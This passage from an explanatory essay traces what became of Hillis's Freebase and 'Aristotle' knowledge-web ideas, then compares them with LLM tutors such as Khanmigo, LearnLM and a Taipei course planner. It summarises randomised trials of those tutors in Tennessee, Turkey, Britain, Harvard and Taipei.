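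Pellissier Tanon and colleagues matched 4.56 million Freebase topics to Wikidata entries, 9.5 percent of the total, and prepared 14 million new statements from them for review. The loss was smaller than the percentage suggests, because unmatched topics had on average fewer than half as many facts as matched ones, and many were recordings or book numbers that the Wikidata community did not want. Freebase also stored many facts twice, once in each direction.

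But most of the prepared statements never got through the review either. One Freebase user, Spencer Kelly, estimated that a volunteer could make 3,000 judgements in a good afternoon. At that rate, 14 million statements would take about 4,700 afternoons. In 2019 Sebastian Hellmann, who directs a related project called DBpedia, said that not much of Freebase had ended up in Wikidata. Marco Fossati, who had worked on the transfer, confirmed that it had stalled and mainly blamed the poor sources. Volunteers had approved or rejected 528,000 of about 10 million statements. Automatic uploads added some more statements to Wikidata.

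Hillis's plan for authorities to certify published explanations might well have had the same problem. A contributor can note a source in a few seconds when entering a fact, but a reviewer may need much longer to find it years later, and there are far fewer reviewers than contributors.

### How much the essay influenced

Most of the evidence for the essay's influence comes from Hillis, who describes Freebase in the addendum as an attempt to build the missing part of Aristotle. Metaweb's ownership of the patent supports his account. In 2007, however, Metaweb's engineers cited Wikipedia and semantic web research as their inspirations and did not mention the essay. The essay therefore seems to have led Hillis to Metaweb, whose data and staff then helped Google build the Knowledge Graph. Giannandrea later became Google's head of search.

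Some admirers have gone much further. Brockman reprinted Hillis's essay in the week after the sale and compared it to Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the 1950 paper that proposed a test for machine intelligence. He wrote that such documents appear only a few times in a century. Brockman had published the essay himself, and the sale to Google prompted his praise, but he did not present the sale as evidence that anyone had built a tutor. Bly (2024) welcomed Hillis as an adviser to his own company in *Danny Hillis, Inventor of the Google Knowledge Graph, Joins System*. That title is also too generous. Hillis co-founded the company that made one of the graph's sources, but Google's engineers built the rest.

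### Knowledge as a shared resource

In *'Better search makes people smarter'*, from October 2016, five months after Freebase closed, Hillis said that Google had paid far too little for Metaweb, but that he loved having built something billions of people used every day. His "Aristotle" essay had promised that the knowledge web would make everyone smarter, and he now credited better search with doing so.

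He was less content when he spoke to Big Think. He had wanted a free database that everyone could use, but it had become "a competitive advantage of Google", and Apple, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft were each working on their own. He thought human knowledge should be a shared resource and feared that a few large companies would keep the best collections of it to themselves.

His response was the Underlay, a proposed public database that he called "my penance for having sold the other one to Google". It would record who said what and leave readers to decide whom to trust. For example, it would record that in 2011 the United Nations gave 39 million as a provisional figure for Sudan's population in 2008, that the figure came from Sudan's census, and that a southern political movement disputed it. Such records would have met the demand for sources that kept so much of Freebase out of Wikidata. Hillis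 suggested using the Underlay to trace false news stories and to compare the evidence for medical treatments, rather than to teach.

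## Tutors built on large language models, compared with Aristotle

Large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce new text in reply to a prompt, can now write the explanations that Freebase lacked. Khan Academy, an American nonprofit with free lessons and exercises, had early access to OpenAI's GPT-4 and launched a tutor called Khanmigo in 2023. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes it as one of the first LLM tutors in American schools. Khanmigo works in a chat window beside each exercise, and Khan Academy designed it to give hints and ask questions instead of supplying answers.

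In 2025 three general chatbots gained modes with a similar purpose: study mode in OpenAI's ChatGPT, guided learning in Google's Gemini and learning mode in Anthropic's Claude. Students have to choose these modes, and can leave them to get a direct answer.

| Part of the design | Aristotle | Typical LLM tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | People write them and the program selects | The model writes them during the conversation |
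| Learner model | One lasting record across subjects | The current chat, sometimes with notes from earlier chats or a separate record of mastery |
| Path | The program plans a chain of explanations | The student's questions or a set course decide the order |
| Certification | Authorities approve explanations in advance | Developers test the tutor as a whole, and people sometimes supply solutions or check messages |
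| Credit and payment | Authors get credit and a share of the income | Schools or users pay the provider |
| Learning from earlier students | Results accumulate for each explanation | Developers retrain the model or revise its instructions |

### Writing explanations instead of selecting them

LLMs remove the part of the plan Hillis considered hardest, getting enough people to write and link the explanations. If a step is missing, an LLM tutor can write it when the learner reaches it. If the learner doesn't understand, the tutor can write another version at almost no cost.

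These explanations can be good enough to teach. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) describes an experiment in which 274 people received hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints in four areas of mathematics. People with ChatGPT's hints gained 17 percent, compared with 1.85 percent for those with no help. ChatGPT's hints did better than the human tutors' hints in all four areas, but the differences were not statistically significant. With about 90 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in either direction, so the title's "equivalent" is too strong.

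### The learner model and the path

Few LLM tutors keep the lasting record that Hillis wanted. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies and found an explicit learner model in only 20. In 14 of those, the tutor used the model to decide what to do next. The review covers research papers, so it does not show how common learner models are in commercial products.

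Some chatbots keep notes between conversations, but these are less informative than a record of mastery. A note from March that a student found fractions hard doesn't show whether the student can do them in June, whereas a cognitive tutor revises its estimate of the student's mastery after every answer. Giving an LLM better information may not be enough. Adak and colleagues cite a test by Borchers and Shou in which LLMs adapted their teaching only slightly to information about a student's errors and skills.

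Khanmigo works alongside Khan Academy's exercise software, which keeps a record of the skills each student has mastered. In Tennessee schools, the software imported each student's score on a standard mathematics test and used it to choose exercises. Khanmigo helped with whatever exercise was on the screen.

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes something closer to Aristotle's planner, built for a Python course in Taipei. The program represents each student by three numbers: how well the student performs at the start, how well they could eventually perform, and how fast they learn. It can't observe these numbers directly, so it keeps many possible combinations and gives more weight to those that fit the student's work. It then simulates many sequences of problems, sets the first problem from the sequence with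 the best predicted result, and repeats the calculation after the student solves it.

In the Taipei system, an LLM supplies much of the evidence about a student's learning. It reads each student's attempts and chats, counts the serious attempts and judges whether the student was looking for an explanation or just the answer. Bayesian knowledge tracing uses only right and wrong answers. Programming students rarely get a problem right on the first attempt, often because of a small typing error, so the method's estimates would show no learning.

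This planner has far fewer choices than the one Hillis imagined. The course modules come in a fixed order, and the program chooses only among four levels of difficulty. It has no map of prerequisites, so it could not work out that an engineer studying fault-tolerant design needs to review probability first.

### Checking, crediting and improving explanations

An LLM tutor writes a new message each time, so the authorities in Hillis's certification scheme would have no fixed text to approve. Researchers have instead given the model correct material to work from, or had a person check every message.

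Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested two tutors based on GPT-4 in a Turkish high school. For one tutor, teachers wrote solutions to every practice problem and notes on common mistakes, which the researchers put in the prompt. The other tutor was given only the problem. In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the researchers report that they asked the second tutor for the answer to each of 57 problems ten times, and it was right 51 percent of the time. GPT-4 is a 2023 model, and the figure no longer reflects how well language models do high-school mathematics.

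In a British trial, human tutors checked every message from LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports five factual errors in 3,617 draft messages, about 0.14 percent. The true rate may be higher, because the errors were found in a review of messages the tutors had changed, which would probably have missed any error a tutor approved. The assessment organisation No More Marking points out that textbooks and older tutoring software can be nearly error-free, especially by the second edition. Hillis's fixed explanations would have shared this advantage.

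Hillis's payment scheme has no obvious equivalent in LLM tutors. An LLM's explanation draws on a huge number of texts without recording which ones, so a provider can't divide its income among authors according to use. In Tennessee, the licence for Khan Academy and Khanmigo costs about $15 per student per year. People still produce much of the material around the model, such as exercises, videos and descriptions of common misconceptions, but they work more like a textbook publisher's staff than like the independent teachers Hillis had in mind.

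Hillis also wanted every explanation to have a record of how well it had worked for other students, which a message written for one student doesn't have. Developers can use past conversations to train a model, and the Taipei system used data from an earlier group of students to make its first estimate for each new student. In 14 of the 88 studies in the review, researchers trained or tested tutors on simulated students. Adak and colleagues warn that simulated students can be easier to teach than real ones, and teachers have found them unrealistically attentive. A tutor trained on them would be badly prepared for students who don't want to talk to it.

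### Two years of Khanmigo in Tennessee

Oreopoulos and Low found many such students in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy and Khanmigo during daily remedial mathematics sessions. The other grades kept their usual mix of small-group teaching, worksheets and other practice software. The trial ran during the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years, and its main analysis covers 6,902 results, each from one student in one term.

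Students in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 standard deviations more per school year, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. In the second year the gain was 0.08, and an estimated 0.14 for students who stayed in the remedial sessions all year. The same test determined students' exercises and measured the results, so the gains may partly reflect practice that suited the test. Results from the separate state exam were not ready when the paper appeared in August 2026.

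Khan Academy suggested that the 0.14 could be the benefit of its exercises and tutor over other educational software. The trial can't separate the effects of the exercises and the tutor, but most of the evidence suggests that the benefit came from the exercises. Students gained about as much per hour of practice as earlier research had found for Khan Academy without Khanmigo. Among students with access to the tutor, those who mastered more skills improved more. After the researchers accounted for mastered skills, students who chatted more with the tutor did not improve more.

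The tutor had little chance to help because students seldom used it. For the second year, Oreopoulos and Low matched messages from 563 students to their work on the exercises. Of these students, 96 percent messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median student used it on only a third of practice days. Even in exercise sessions that included a mistake, the median student wrote to Khanmigo just 17 percent of the time.

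Of the messages students sent, 39 percent were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions and 24 percent were clicks on suggested prompts. Another 13 percent were minimal replies such as "idk" or requests for the answer, and 9 percent were off-task, including requests for jokes and raps. Only 14.5 percent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. This figure may understate how much students were thinking, since a short answer is a reasonable reply to a tutor that keeps asking short questions.

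Khan Academy's leaders had acknowledged that Khanmigo was "a non-event" for most students, who often struggled to think of questions to ask it. In January 2026 the organisation made the chat window open automatically, but students did not write to it detectably more often. Later that year, after the trial's sessions had ended, Khan Academy introduced a broader redesign that activates Khanmigo throughout practice, so the trial did not test the current version.

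LA School Report describes a June 2026 Stanford study that found low use of an AI tutoring program other than Khanmigo. Students were expected to use the program for two 30-minute sessions a week, but they averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another.

In a shorter experiment in Hamilton County, reported in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues isolated the tutor's effect by giving more than 6,000 middle-school students a class period of mathematics practice on the same software, with or without an LLM tutor. They also required some students, chosen at random, to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Students with the tutor worked more slowly but recovered from mistakes in fewer attempts. Among students under the three-in-a-row rule, those with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher a week later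 on material from the first exercise they had practised, though the difference was only marginally significant. Without the tutor, the rule led students to practise more but did not clearly improve their scores on the later test.

### Trials with larger effects

The most favourable result comes from an introductory physics course at Harvard. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) found that students learned significantly more in less time with an LLM tutor than in class. The comparison was demanding because the classes used active learning, in which students work on problems together and get feedback from the teacher. According to Liang's *AI tutoring outperforms active learning*, the study included 194 students, who used the tutor at home. Each student took one lesson in class and another with the tutor, in random order. Their gains on a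 test given immediately afterwards were roughly twice as large with the tutor as in class.

KQED reported that Kestin had given the tutor the same feedback notes he planned to use in class and instructed it to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. Some of the tutor's success is therefore due to his lesson plan. The study covered two lessons and tested students immediately afterward, so it can't show whether they would keep using the tutor or remember what they had learned.

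The Turkish trial shows how an LLM can do harm. Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand students in four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023. After a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised with the plain GPT-4 tutor, the safeguarded one or just their books and notes. The safeguarded tutor had the teachers' solutions and was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. All the students then took an exam without help.

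| Group | Average practice score | Average exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Plain tutor | 42% | 27% |
| Safeguarded tutor | 65% | 32% |

The scores for the two tutor groups are estimates, adjusted for differences such as students' earlier grades. Students with the plain tutor did better during practice and worse in the exam, but they did not think they had learned less. The safeguards prevented this harm but did not improve exam scores. Students with the safeguarded tutor still believed they had done better.

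The British trial took place in May and June 2025 and involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools. They used Eedi, a mathematics website that offers written hints and online chats with human tutors. When a student got the first question in a unit wrong, Eedi gave a hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM under human supervision. On a second attempt at the same question, 93 percent succeeded after a LearnLM chat, 91 percent after a human one and 65 percent after a hint.

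LearnLM's students also did better on the first question of the next unit, where 66 percent succeeded, compared with 61 percent of those who had chatted with a human tutor and 56 percent of those who had read a hint. The lead over human tutors is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval running from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The lead over hints is much more certain.

The Taipei trial tested whether planning a student's path improves an LLM tutor. Over five months in 2025, students at ten high schools took the same Python course with the same chatbot. Chung and colleagues randomly assigned half of them to problems chosen by the planner and the other half to a fixed sequence from easy to hard. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with the planner scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI. The difference was 0.22 standard deviations for beginners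 and almost zero for students who already knew some Python.

Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the planner seems to have helped by keeping students working longer on each one. Students with the planner also asked the chatbot more often for explanations instead of just answers. Chung and colleagues say that the exam gain equals six to nine months of schooling by some estimates, but this comparison treats an exam in one Python course like a general school test. The trial is the best evidence so far for Hillis's idea that a program should use a learner model to choose what comes next.

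### Why the results differ

In Tennessee, a student who made a mistake usually had to decide to ask for help and describe the difficulty. In Britain, Eedi opened the chat after the mistake, and the students thought they were talking to a person. At Harvard, the tutor delivered the lesson, so students had to use it. The British and Harvard results therefore show what an LLM tutor can do once a conversation has started, while the Tennessee result also depends on whether students start one.

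Withholding answers stops students from copying, but it can also remove their reason for opening the chat. One Tennessee student told Khanmigo to just give the answer, because there was no point in redoing a question they had already got wrong. The three-in-a-row rule gave students a better reason to seek an explanation, since copying one answer would not help with the next question.

Human tutors also supervised LearnLM in the British trial. They sent about three-quarters of its drafts with little or no change. Of their edits, 44 percent adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a student had lost patience, and another 20 percent changed the tone or persona. LearnLM had no record of earlier sessions, so one tutor missed being able to greet a student she had already helped twice. The trial didn't test how students would have reacted to the drafts without the tutors'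 edits.

The length of the trials probably explains less. Novelty may inflate the gains in short studies, but the gains in Tennessee were, if anything, larger in the second year, when students practised more. A bigger problem is that few researchers check what students remember later. Of the 88 studies in the review by Adak and colleagues, ten measured learning in real students and only one tested delayed recall or the ability to apply the learning to new material.

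### What a better model would change

Better models now avoid most of the errors that GPT-4 made in Turkey, but fewer errors would probably not have prevented the harm. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students did worse in the exam mainly because they had used the plain tutor as a "crutch", not because its mistakes had misled them. Students could have relied even more on a more accurate model.

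Improving pacing is more promising. A model that detected a student's frustration, kept a record of earlier sessions and stopped asking questions at the right time could make many of the British tutors' edits unnecessary. Adding voice or letting the model watch a student work might also get more students to talk with it, but the Tennessee trial tested neither.

Students who don't want to learn the material would probably benefit least from a better model. A 2026 meta-analysis of university studies, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant difference in learning between older and newer versions of ChatGPT. But the versions it discusses, 3.5 and 4, are both old now, and such comparisons can easily miss a real difference.

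### Adults who want to learn

The trials are consistent with Hillis's decision to start with adults who had a reason to learn. The Taipei students had volunteered, as The Hechinger Report noted, and could earn a certificate to use in college applications. The Harvard students were taking a university course, while the Tennessee students were behind in mathematics and had to attend. But these groups differed in many other ways, and none of the trials studied adults at work.

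An adult may also want to finish a job rather than learn. Students in the Turkish trial had a good reason to get the right answer by any means, because their practice scores counted towards their grades. An engineer with a deadline is in a similar position, and could ask an LLM for a finished fault-tolerant design without learning the subject.
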